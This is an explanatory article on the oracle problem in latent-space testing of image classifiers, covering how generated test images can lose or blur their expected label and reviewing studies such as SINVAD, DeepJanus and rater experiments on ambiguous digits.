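# Ambiguous labels and the oracle problem in latent-space testing of image classifiers

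## What must a tester know before calling a prediction wrong?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Developers usually judge it on a test set of images that people have labelled and that were not used in training. No test set covers every image a classifier will receive in use, so software engineers have built test generators, which create new images to find ones the classifier gets wrong. Many of these tools use a generative model, a neural network that turns a vector (a list of numbers) into an image. The tool starts from a seed, an image or vector for which the classifier gives the right answer, and adjusts the vector step by step until the answer changes.

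The classifier's new prediction is a mistake only if its old one is still right for the new image, which nobody has labelled. The tester therefore assumes a class for the image, the expected label, and reports a failure whenever the prediction differs. People who look at the images afterwards often see a different class or cannot settle on one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe counting failures within a fixed budget as the standard way to compare test generators. Wrong expected labels therefore distort the ranking of the generators as well as the assessment of the classifier.

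### The oracle problem in ordinary software

Every software test needs a procedure for telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research since 1978, calls this procedure a test oracle. A tester who does not know the correct output for a test input cannot recognise a failure, and the difficulty of knowing that output is called the oracle problem.

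*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it correctly returns "false", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A tester who remembers only that leap years are divisible by 4 would wrongly report a bug. That tester can look up the rule, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

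Testers rely on partial checks. They can require that any year reported as a leap year be divisible by four, or they can run two programs that should agree and treat a difference as a possible bug. Such checks let errors through. Barr and colleagues describe these limits by comparing real oracles with a ground-truth oracle, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. The divide-by-four check is complete because it never rejects a correct answer, but it is unsound because it passes a program that reports 1900 as a leap year.

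Mughal and Bilal, who review oracles built with language models, suggest asking what one would point to in defence of any verdict. They hold that the kind of authority behind a verdict limits how far anyone should trust it, though they acknowledge that this is a conceptual claim and not a measurement. A verdict about leap years rests on a rule. There is no such rule for images, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a 9, and this is why developers train a classifier.

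Barr and colleagues treat the human tester as the final source of oracle information when nothing else is adequate, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the stronger view that the end user is the only possible oracle. But human labels cost money, and companies usually buy them from outside firms. People also disagree about what is correct. Even for ordinary software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption of a single true oracle as unreasonable, because one engineer or user may expect something different from another. Its practical solution is to let the author of a code change decide what the code should do. One could likewise ask the writer of a handwritten digit what it was meant to be, but a generated digit has no writer to ask.

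### How a vector becomes an image, and an image becomes a score

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one softmax score per class. The scores are never negative and always add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If an image gets 0.51 for "4", 0.47 for "9" and a total of 0.02 for the other eight digits, the classifier returns "4", but it might return "9" for a slightly different image. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The scores describe the classifier and guarantee nothing about the image, although engineers often read them as confidence, and a digit classifier's scores add up to one even when the image is a photograph of a car.

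Test generators use these scores for guidance. The search that Maryam and colleagues built takes the score of the expected class and subtracts the highest score of any other class. With an expected label of "9", the image above gives 0.47 − 0.51 = −0.04, and any result below zero counts as a failure. Because this calculation relies on the expected label, the search cannot detect when that label no longer fits the image.

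Changing pixels one at a time would be a poor way to find new images. MNIST, a widely used dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all possible combinations of 784 grey values look like noise. A generative model learns to turn vectors from a latent space into images that resemble the real ones it was trained on. Changing a latent vector can alter a digit's slant or style while keeping it looking like handwriting. The vectors are usually short, but that is not their only advantage. Maryam and colleagues used 100 numbers for one of their MNIST models, while their diffusion model needed 16,384, far more than the 784 pixels in each image.

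Three kinds of generative model matter here.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the difference between original and rebuilt image while keeping the latent vectors close to a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Small steps in the resulting latent space tend to give small changes in the image.
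- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The results often look more realistic than a VAE's, but training is less stable. A conditional GAN also takes the desired class as input.
- A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image little by little. To make a new image it starts from noise and removes it in steps. Stable Diffusion, the model that Maryam and colleagues used, also takes a text prompt, which can name the class.

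The tester's basis for the expected label depends on the generative model. With a VAE, the tester can encode a real image from the dataset and use its label for every image derived from it. With a conditional GAN or Stable Diffusion, the tester draws a random vector and specifies a class, which becomes the expected label.

### Validity, realism and ambiguity

A conventional program can reject a bad input, as when a square-root function for real numbers raises an error on a negative number. An image classifier accepts any array of pixels of the right size, so an animal classifier shown a car will return an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define an input as valid if a person can confidently assign it a class from the classifier's task. By this definition, the photograph of the car is invalid for the animal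 classifier, even if it is sharp.

An image does not have to be realistic to be valid. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal. In their own experiments, the tool DeepJanus redrew photographed house numbers as black-and-white outlines that look nothing like the photographs, but raters could still read a digit in many of them. Some authors call any image that differs from the training data "invalid", even if it plainly shows a single class, but such an image is valid in Riccio and Tonella's sense.

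An image may also have more than one defensible label. *Generating and detecting true ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2023) calls an image x truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the probability that x belongs to class c according to the ground truth, is above zero for more than one class. In a simple task such as reading digits, where people know the subject perfectly, P(c | x) is in effect the share of competent people who would choose c. Taken literally, the definition makes an image truly ambiguous even if only one competent person in a thousand would label it differently. A study with a handful of raters per image could not reliably detect so small a share.

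Softmax scores are easy to confuse with P(c | x) because both sum to one over the classes. A classifier can be unsure because it was poorly trained, and better training can remove that kind of doubt. Training cannot remove ambiguity, because the image lacks the information that would settle its class. Ambiguity is therefore a property of the task, regardless of where a particular classifier's decision boundary lies.

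A classifier can be undecided about an image that is not ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues ranked the 10,000 MNIST test images by the entropy of a classifier's softmax scores, which is zero when one class takes the whole score and grows as the scores spread out. Among the 300 images with the highest entropy, they found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous to them, and only a few of those were clearly so. The other 282 included invalid images and ordinary digits on which the classifier failed to favour one class. The selection was subjective and covered only one classifier, but the result is still a good reason not to infer ambiguity from a classifier's indecision. It is more plausible that ambiguous images leave a classifier undecided, and Weiss and colleagues would expect such images to lie close to the decision boundary of a well-trained classifier.

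An image can be both valid and ambiguous. If half the raters confidently see a 4 and the other half confidently see a 9, the image is ambiguous, but it still meets Riccio and Tonella's condition for validity because each rater can confidently assign it a class. It would fail that condition if every rater hesitated between the two digits.

### A generated 9 that the classifier calls a 4

Maryam and colleagues show three generated images with the expected label "9", all of which a classifier got wrong. People read one as a 9 and another as a different digit, and the third isn't a digit. An ambiguous shape is a fourth possibility. Suppose the classifier returns "4" in all four cases.

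If the image is clearly a 9, then P(9 | x) is 1 and any other prediction is wrong. If raters agree with the expected label, the tester has a confirmed failure and a useful example of what the classifier cannot do.

The generated image may be a clear 4. If so, the search has turned a 9 into a 4, and the classifier's prediction is correct but the expected label is wrong. A tester who adds this image to the training data as a 9 will be training the classifier on a mislabelled example.

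It may be a shape between the two, with competent people splitting evenly. Neither "4" nor "9" is then wrong. One could still object to a classifier that gives "4" a score of 0.99, or that returns "7", but that is a different complaint from "expected 9, got 4". (Weiss and colleagues make such images on purpose, with a tool called AmbiGuess, to test programs that monitor classifiers.)

The generated image may also show no digit. The classifier must still choose one of the ten digits, though none is right. Perhaps the system around the classifier should have rejected the image, but the classifier has not mistaken one digit for another.

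Only the clear 9 is certainly an error. A tester who takes the expected label for granted counts four failures.

In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the expected label is an incomplete oracle here because it rejects the prediction "4" for a clear 4. It can also be unsound. If the search turns the 9 into a clear 4 and the classifier still returns "9", the prediction is wrong but matches the expected label, so the search does not report it. Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues could measure how often this happens, because both groups showed raters only images that the tools had reported as failures. Checking those images by hand corrects for false alarms but does not find the errors that the tools missed.

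Riccio and Tonella measure label preservation, the share of valid generated images that raters still place in the expected class. Validity alone doesn't distinguish an image that is still a clear 9 from one that has become a clear 4. A tool that turned every 9 into a perfect 4 would score 100% on validity and zero on label preservation, and studies with raters have found real tools not far from that extreme. Label preservation is measured only on valid images, so if 80% of a tool's reported failures are valid and label preservation is 50%, then 40% of the reported failures are confirmed.

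### Labels that were doubtful before the search began

All this assumes that the seed's own label is right. Even testing that stays within a labelled dataset can face an oracle problem, because some of the labels may be wrong. In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) looked for doubtful labels by running four well-known classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, each of which has one label out of a thousand. Each classifier had the official label among its five highest-scoring classes for more than 90% of the images, but for 2,269 images (4.5%) none of the four did. Liem and Panichella reason that when several strong models depart from a label in the same way, the label may be at fault.

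Some of what they found resembles the cases of the generated 9. All four models classify one image labelled "bucket" as "baseball" with a score of 1.0, and the baseball is the more prominent object. The dataset has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", although they name the same thing, and across the four models, 114 predictions gave one of these classes when the label was the other. The standard cropping procedure removed the kneepad from one image, so the models received a white patch.

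The 4.5% is the share of images with suspect labels and should not be read as the rate of wrong labels. Some of the 2,269 are surely the models' mistakes, and Liem and Panichella discuss examples without counting the wrong labels. Their method can also miss wrong labels, since all four models learned from the same training set and may have picked up its errors. A high score doesn't show that a label is correct either. Training with one label per image rewards a score of 1.0 for "beach wagon" even though the car's wheels, which have their own class, are clearly visible.

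Test generators have a partial safeguard. The search of Maryam and colleagues stops if the classifier's prediction for the seed differs from the expected label. This check would screen out the bucket that every model classifies as a baseball, but not a wrong label that the classifier has learned to reproduce. A computer labeled "notebook" also passes if the classifier predicts "notebook", and if the search then changes the prediction to "laptop", the tool reports a failure.

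## Why does the search end at images that people find hard to label?

During a search, the classifier may stop ranking the expected class first either because it misclassifies an image that still shows that class or because the image no longer shows it. The better the classifier is, the harder it is to find a clear image that it misclassifies.

### One search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate latent vectors, drops the worst and builds new ones from the rest.

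1. The generator turns the seed vector into an image. If the classifier's prediction for this image differs from the expected label, the search ends without a result.
2. The algorithm makes 25 altered copies of the seed. This is called mutation and follows the formula z′ = z + ε·δ, where z is the original vector, δ is the step size and ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each entry of z.
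3. The generator turns the 25 vectors into images and the classifier scores them. The algorithm keeps the ten vectors on which the expected class does worst against its strongest rival.
4. If a rival class has overtaken the expected class on any of the ten, the algorithm returns the image with the widest gap and stops.
5. Otherwise it compares the best result so far with that of the previous round. If there is no change, it doubles δ. If there is a change, it sets δ back to its starting value.
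6. The algorithm builds 15 new vectors to replace the ones it dropped. For each, it picks two of the ten survivors, cuts both at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other, which is called crossover. It then mutates the new vector and clamps it, moving any entry outside the range seen during the generator's training back to the edge of that range.
7. The algorithm returns to step 3 with the new group, for at most 250 rounds.

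Maryam and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that clamping is essential for keeping images valid, but it does not keep them in the same class. With a VAE trained on all ten digits, the permitted range covers the vectors of every digit, so a search that starts from a 9 can reach a valid 4 without leaving that range. Doubling δ may make this more likely. When a seed shows its class so clearly that small changes don't affect the scores, the search makes larger ones, and five stalled rounds in a row multiply the step by 32.

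The starting value of the step size, δ, strongly affects how many failures the search reports. With a VAE on MNIST, Maryam and colleagues had 99 usable seeds. When δ began at a ten-thousandth of the range of latent values, the search found a failure for only four of them within 250 rounds. When δ began at a thousandth of the range, it found one for all 99, after 63 rounds on average. The classifier had an accuracy of 99.46%, so at least some of those 99 images were probably not clear digits that it had misread.

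### What the search removes from the image

The quantity that the algorithm lowers is called the fitness function. For an image x with expected class e, it is

f(x) = s_e(x) − max s_i(x), taken over all classes i other than e,

where s_i(x) is the classifier's softmax score for class i. The search stops when f falls below zero. Because the scores add up to one, the expected class must by then have a score of less than one half.

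Suppose the classifier is perfect, meaning that its score for each class equals P(c | x), the share of competent people who would choose class c for image x. When f is below zero, fewer than half of these people would choose the expected label, and more would choose the classifier's prediction, so every failure the search reports would be a false alarm. The search would still report failures, because it needs only an image that no longer belongs to the expected class, and a generator that can draw all ten digits can supply one. A tester who only counted failures could not distinguish this perfect classifier from a bad one.

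Real classifiers are not perfect, but a good one usually gives high scores to the classes that people see in an image. Lowering its score for "9" therefore tends to lower P(9 | x) too, by removing whatever made the image look like a 9.

A search in pixel space can avoid this. A tool such as DLFuzz adds noise to the seed image, and hundreds of changes in grey value, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change in the classifier's score while a person still sees the same digit. A generative model trained on handwriting rarely produces such noise, so a latent-space search has to change features the model can vary, such as the slant of a stroke or the gap at the top of a 4. Closing that gap makes the 4 look like a 9. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) reports that in StyleGAN2, a GAN that splits its latent vector into layers, the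 first three layers tend to control shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. Changing the colour is probably less likely to affect the correct label than changing the shape, at least for digits.

Riccio and Tonella's later comparison of tools partly supports this difference between pixels and latent vectors. On MNIST, images from DLFuzz nearly always kept the seed's digit, while those from SINVAD and another latent-space tool often showed a different one. On ImageNet, they found no clear difference. The risk seems greatest where a small change of shape can turn one class into another.

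### A one-dimensional example

The effect of classifier quality is easiest to see in an invented case. Let the latent space consist of a single number z. Images of class A have values of z that follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and images of class B follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Both classes are equally common. Dividing the density of B at z by the density of A gives exp(4z), so the ideal probability of A is

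P(A | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(4z)).

This is above 0.999 at z = −2, the centre of A, and exactly one half at z = 0. We assume people's answers follow the same formula.

The classifier predicts A below some value of z and B above it. A search that starts from A increases z until it reaches this boundary. The table shows the share of people who would still agree with the expected label at that point, for searches from either class.

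| Classifier's boundary | Accuracy | Search from A: share who see A | Search from B: share who see B |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 (poor) | 92.0% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| z = −0.1 (good) | 97.7% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| z = 0 (ideal) | 97.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The poor classifier starts to predict B while the image is still obviously an A, so the search from A finds a genuine error. The good classifier still labels such images correctly, so the search has to continue until the image is almost halfway between the classes. The failure it reports is therefore more ambiguous, and four in ten people would agree with the classifier.

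A real search moves in steps, so it usually lands slightly past the boundary. Suppose it overshoots by 0.3. With the poor classifier, it ends at z = −0.7, where 94% of people still see an A, so the overshoot hardly matters. With the good classifier, it ends at z = 0.2, where only 31% see an A, so the expected label is wrong.

The last column of the table complicates this. A search from B against the poor classifier passes through all the ambiguous images without the prediction changing and stops at an image that is clearly an A. The classifier labels that image correctly, and the expected label is wrong. If a tester searched equally often from both classes, the average support for the expected label would be one half for every classifier in the table. Improving the classifier makes the images more ambiguous but doesn't change that average.

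In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, the two directions are unlikely to cancel so neatly. A poor classifier's boundary will be too close to a given seed in some directions and too far from it in others. An algorithm that keeps the best ten of 25 candidates and stops at the first failure should tend to find where the boundary is too close. If so, the search from A better indicates what a poor classifier yields. This is a guess about how searches behave, and it needs checking against a real comparison of good and bad classifiers.

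### A strong and a weak digit classifier

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) trained the same network twice on the MNIST training images, changing only the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the network. One version reached a test accuracy of 99.11% and the other 84.34%. They expected a good classifier to misread a 5 only once the digit had become unrecognisable or had turned into something like a 6.

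The study's tool, DeepJanus, traces a digit as a vector drawing made of curves and moves the points that control those curves. It searches for pairs of similar images where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong, using the same difference between class scores to guide the search toward the boundary. DeepJanus has no generative model or latent vectors, so the study is only indirect evidence about latent-space search. It is still relevant because moving a control point changes the shape of a digit, as a latent step often does.

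Riccio and Tonella took 90 misclassified images for each classifier, nine per digit, and divided them among 20 crowdworkers. Each worker said which digit an image showed and rated their confidence from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident).

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.11% | 84.34% |
| Images read as the seed's digit | 69 of 90 (77%) | 82 of 90 (91%) |
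| Mean confidence when read as the seed's digit | 0.46 | 1.52 |

The difference in the number of recognised images would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). The odds that a worker read the seed's digit were about a third as high for the strong classifier's images as for the weak one's. The confidence ratings are perhaps better evidence of ambiguity, since they differ between the two classifiers even among images that workers read as the tester expected. The typical rating was between "borderline" and "quite confident" for the strong classifier, compared with between "quite confident" and "very confident" for the weak one.

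In a second survey, pairs of workers compared an image from each classifier and chose the one that was easier to recognise. Both chose the weak classifier's image in 77 cases and the strong classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. (These add up to 100, although the design provides for only 90 such comparisons, so the total may include the ten attention checks.)

All this agrees with the one-dimensional example, but the study compares only two classifiers. Also, only one person labelled each image in the first survey, so a slip of attention looks the same as a real ambiguity. The workers also had to choose a digit. Riccio and Tonella call the 29 images that workers did not read as the seed's digit "invalid", but some may have been clear examples of another digit, which would make them valid by the definition in their later study.

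They also measured how far the failing images lay from a clean digit in a handwriting-style font, this time using only seeds that showed a 5. The average distance was 10.60 for the strong classifier and 10.33 for the weak one, a small gap but large compared with the variation between runs. When they repeated the measurement with DLFuzz, which changes pixels, the distances were 9.89 for the strong classifier and 9.98 for the weak one, with no significant difference. This is what one would expect if pixel noise can change a prediction without changing the digit.

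The same pattern appeared in a test of two systems for steering a simulated car, where a written standard replaced human judgement. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its bends met American highway guidelines. One of the 142 roads on which the better system left its lane was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse system. This makes it less likely that the digit result merely reflected how the crowdworkers happened to answer.

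Riccio and Tonella regard failures on unreadable images as a good sign. A classifier that fails only on such images passes their test. A tester who counts every reported failure as an error would conclude from the same images that the classifier had failed.

### Seeds that the search throws away

The algorithm first discards any seed that the classifier gets wrong. Maryam and colleagues explain that the search is meant to find a small change that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. DeepJanus also accepts only correctly classified seeds, and Mimicry, a tool by Weißl and colleagues, replaces a misclassified seed because it is "already failure-inducing".

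But a misclassified seed that gets discarded may be the kind of error a tester wants to find. No search has pushed it towards another class, so if it is a clear image of the expected class, the classifier has made a plain mistake. In the one-dimensional example, the poor classifier gets 15.9% of the seeds from A wrong, and most people would still see an A in about six in seven of these. The good classifier gets 2.9% wrong, and most people would see an A in about one in five of those. Discarding misclassified seeds therefore loses more genuine errors when the classifier is poor than when it is good.

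It is hard to say how much is lost in practice. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Maryam and colleagues generated 100 seeds with Stable Diffusion and discarded 13. Their classifier had an accuracy of 86.38%, so it would be expected to get about 14 ordinary images in 100 wrong. Many of the 13 may therefore have been ordinary classifier errors, but the raters never saw them. The VAE for ImageNet produced only 14 usable seeds out of 100 for the class "teddy bear", which Maryam and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of its images, so most of the 86 discarded seeds were probably bad pictures. A tester could find out which discarded seeds were classifier errors, with little extra work, by showing them to raters along with the reported failures.

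Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use a stricter filter that requires the classifier to give the seed's class a high score and a clear lead over the next class. They can make a rejected seed usable by moving its latent vector towards the average latent vector, which makes the image more typical. Seeds recovered this way tend to lie near the decision boundary, and they produced 12 of the 15 MNIST failures that human annotators accepted as valid in this experiment. A seed's starting position therefore strongly influences which failures the tester sees.

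Some tools also aim directly for the boundary. Mimicry searches for images on which two classes have equal scores, and Merabishvili and colleagues describe boundary testing as a search in regions of "near-ambiguity". They mean ambiguity for the classifier, and people may not be undecided about the same images. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) show a region between the digits 8 and 9 where a classifier gives each a score of about 0.5. They note that many images there still look plausible, and they do not treat a changed prediction as proof of an error.

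### When people and classifiers disagree about what is ambiguous

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this question with human participants in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They steered a diffusion model towards images on which a classifier's scores were evenly split between two chosen digits, or on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images.

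People gave differing answers for more than half of the images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two digits Wei and colleagues had aimed for. Images on a classifier's boundary evidently often divide people, mostly between the expected digits. But each image received only about six answers on average, and a single dissenting answer, perhaps a careless one, was enough to make an image count as divisive.

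A second result weakens the link between a classifier's indecision and people's disagreement. Wei and colleagues compared the spread of a classifier's scores for each image with the spread of people's answers. For VGG, a common type of image classifier, the rank correlation was only 0.08, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The first figure may be low partly because Wei and colleagues chose only images near some classifier's boundary, which leaves less variation to compare. Even so, before the further training, VGG's indecision was a very poor guide to which of these images people would disagree about.

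The argument assumes that lowering the classifier's score for a class also removes what people use to recognise that class. It fails if the classifier relies on something that people ignore, because the search can change that instead. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues (2024) in which small image changes designed to mislead standard networks had no effect on human perception, while changes designed to mislead networks trained to resist such attacks did. Maryam and colleagues cite a study by Tian and colleagues, which found that classifiers often depend more on an object's surroundings than on the object itself. For example, a generator can easily change the table under a pizza. If the classifier then stops predicting "pizza", it has made a real mistake, and people can still easily label the image.

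This can happen even with a very accurate classifier. The one-dimensional example can be extended with a second number, w, that describes the background. In the dataset, w follows the same distributions as z, centred on −2 for class A and on 2 for class B, and the two are independent within each class. People look only at z. The classifier gives the background three times as much weight as the object and predicts B when z + 3w is above zero. Its accuracy on this dataset is 99.4%, while the best possible accuracy from z alone is 97.7%. A search that starts at the centre of A and takes the shortest route to the boundary changes mainly the background. It ends at z = −1.2 and w = 0.4, where 99% of people still see an A.

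High accuracy makes ambiguous failures more likely only if the classifier achieves it by using the same features that people use. This was a reasonable assumption in the DeepJanus study, because MNIST images show little besides the shape of a digit on a plain black background. For photographs, a tester would first have to check the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

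## When can a generated image keep the label of its seed?

When a tester alters a labelled image, the simplest expected label for the result is the original label. This is seed-label inheritance, and it assumes that a small alteration does not change the image's class.

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, in which a tester checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs relate as they should. According to *SINVAD* (2020), the workshop paper that introduced the latent-space tool of that name, image testers expect a classifier to behave the same after they add noise that people can ignore or change something irrelevant, such as the weather. This rule is safe because it covers only changes that do not affect the class, but a program cannot identify those changes. It can only measure how large a change is, so designers of test generators keep the changes small and hope that they are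 also irrelevant.

### Three meanings of a wrong prediction

Researchers who study adversarial examples, images that someone has altered to mislead a classifier, ran into the same difficulty. Let x be the seed and x′ the altered image, h the classifier's prediction and c the correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful alteration in use:

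- h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the prediction is wrong for the altered image.
- h(x′) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the seed's label.
- h(x′) ≠ h(x): the prediction has changed.

Only the first guarantees a mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that testers usually cannot measure it because nobody has labelled x′. The second is seed-label inheritance, and the third needs no label.

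Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which all three agree. The classifier must classify the seed correctly, and the correct label must be the same for every image close to the seed. A tool can meet the first condition by discarding misclassified seeds. The second condition is the assumption behind seed-label inheritance, and a tool cannot test it by comparing predictions.

### How small is small enough?

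Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make people see a different digit. They turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of its 784 pixels. In another experiment, they let every pixel change by at most 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Their program changed the digit's label in 37% of cases, and their edits by hand changed it in 88%. They counted a change as successful only if more than 70% of the people labelling the image agreed on the new digit. These are worst cases, since they were trying to change the class. A latent-space search tries to change the classifier's prediction, which is often nearly the same aim when the classifier is good.

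Building a distance measure that matches people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could always label a new image correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and finding the nearest. The same difficulty applies to any distance between images, including the distance between the latent vectors that an encoder assigns to them.

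A tester could use something weaker than an aligned distance. A generated image can safely keep its seed's label as long as the step from the seed is shorter than the smallest change that would move that seed into another class. But this safe distance differs from seed to seed, and to find it the tester has to know where people stop seeing the original class.

The one-dimensional example above, with class A centred on −2 and class B on 2, shows how much it can differ. Suppose we move each of two seeds 1.2 towards B.

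| Seed | Share who see A in the seed | After the step | Share who see A now |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −2 | over 99.9% | z = −0.8 | 96% |
| z = −1 | 98% | z = 0.2 | 31% |

Almost everyone would label both seeds A, and each generated image is the same latent distance from its seed, but only the first image keeps its seed's label. With a seed even closer to the border, a much shorter step would change the label. A generated image is most likely to keep its seed's label when the seed is a typical example of its class and the step is short, or when the step changes something people ignore, such as the background.

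Equal steps in a real latent space also may not produce equal changes in the image. Riccio and Tonella blame a lack of continuity in the latent space for the invalid images that generative-model tools produced in their study.

An image can lose its seed's label even before the first step, because the autoencoder may rebuild the seed poorly. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), the journal version of the SINVAD work, shows an untypical 7 that VAEs with very short latent vectors rebuilt as a 3, a 9 or a 4. Kang and colleagues also rebuilt small ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Their classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of the copies from a very deep VAE and 32.6% of those from a simple one. Some of this loss may be due to blur that people could see through, but some copies may no longer have shown their class.

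### SINVAD looks for the nearest image with a new prediction

SINVAD encodes a test image with a VAE, changes the latent vector and decodes the result. For MNIST, the vector has 400 entries. The tool's two search algorithms serve different goals.

The first is hill climbing, which adds a random number from a standard normal distribution to one entry of the vector, keeps the change if the image scores better on the test goal, and moves on to the next entry. Kang and colleagues used it to find images with a chosen degree of surprise, a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training images. The results looked like digits, whereas the same search on pixels produced images that looked like noise or had noise added.

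The second is a genetic algorithm, which SINVAD uses to find images on the decision boundary. Its fitness function for an image i with seed i₀ is

f(i) = ∞ if the prediction for i is the same as for i₀, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise,

where E is the encoder. The algorithm minimises f, so it rejects every image that keeps the old prediction and prefers, among the rest, the one closest to the seed in latent space. A variant accepts only images that the classifier assigns to a chosen target class. The algorithm also resets randomly chosen entries of a vector to the seed's values, which speeds up the search.

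The search of Maryam and colleagues stops at the first failure, whereas SINVAD keeps moving back towards the seed after finding one, so it ends close to the classifier's decision boundary. On the MNIST images it generated, the classifier's two highest scores differed by 0.06 on average, compared with almost 1.00 on ordinary test images.

For a given seed and direction, the nearest image with a new prediction is the one most likely to keep the seed's label. But with a good classifier, even that image will look ambiguous to people. The workshop paper shows one that could be a 4 or a 9 and describes SINVAD's border images as "semantically 'in between'". *SINVAD* set out to find such images, whose class "is unclear even to humans".

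For the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches from each digit to each other digit. From 4 to "9", 940 searches succeeded, compared with only 182 from 0 to "1". The same classifier had mistaken only 7 of the 982 fours in the MNIST test set for nines. Kang and colleagues remark that it is easier to draw a 4 that looks like a 9 than a 3 that looks like a 4, and they find that the success rates roughly follow how similar the digits look. They still label the rows of their chart by what each image "looks like", meaning the digit of its seed. If success depends on how easily one digit turns into the other, many of those 940 images probably came to look like nines.

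Kang and colleagues used these success rates to compare classifiers, not to count errors. They deliberately mixed up some of the training labels, and the rates rose with the amount of mixing. For mixtures of up to 10%, the correlation on MNIST was 0.88, against 0.53 for the ordinary test error. This use does not require any single image to keep its label. Kang and colleagues state that their VAEs are "not producing labeled inputs" and suggest a possible remedy, a generator that takes the class as an input. It was mainly other researchers, comparing SINVAD with their own tools, who counted its images as failures.

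### What Kang and colleagues asked their raters

Kang and colleagues wanted to show that SINVAD searches a space of realistic images. Since pixel noise can mislead a classifier without changing what people see, they reasoned that images that also confuse people would be evidence for this.

They took 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten letters. From each seed they made one boundary image with SINVAD and one with each of two well-known pixel attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the method of Carlini and Wagner. Including the seeds, this gave 400 images per dataset. About 300 crowdworkers per dataset rated 33 images each, ten from each method and three real ones, so each altered image received about 30 ratings.

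Raters did not name the digit. For each image they saw two classes, the seed's and the rival on the other side of the boundary, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the image resembled each. The confusion score is

5 − |rating for the rival − rating for the seed's class|.

A clear 7 that gets 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" has a confusion score of 1, the minimum. An image that gets 3 for both has the maximum score of 5.

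SINVAD's images scored higher for confusion than FGSM's, which ranked second, on both datasets (p < 0.001), with a small to medium effect. Of the four images that shared a seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55% of cases for MNIST and 58% for EMNIST. People also spent an average of 7.20 seconds on SINVAD's MNIST images, compared with 6.13 seconds on real ones. The difference in time between SINVAD's and FGSM's images was tiny, and on EMNIST it was not statistically significant.

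Kang and colleagues chose not to ask about realism, and they acknowledge that the confusion score does not show whether an image is valid. Meaningless noise could score 5, since it resembles neither class. To rule this out, they added the two ratings together and got averages of 6.12 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 6.24 for real ones, a difference that was not significant. These totals are reasonable evidence against noise, which should total near 2, but they are little help in judging ambiguity, because a clear 7 (5 + 1) and an even mixture of 7 and 9 (3 + 3) have the same total.

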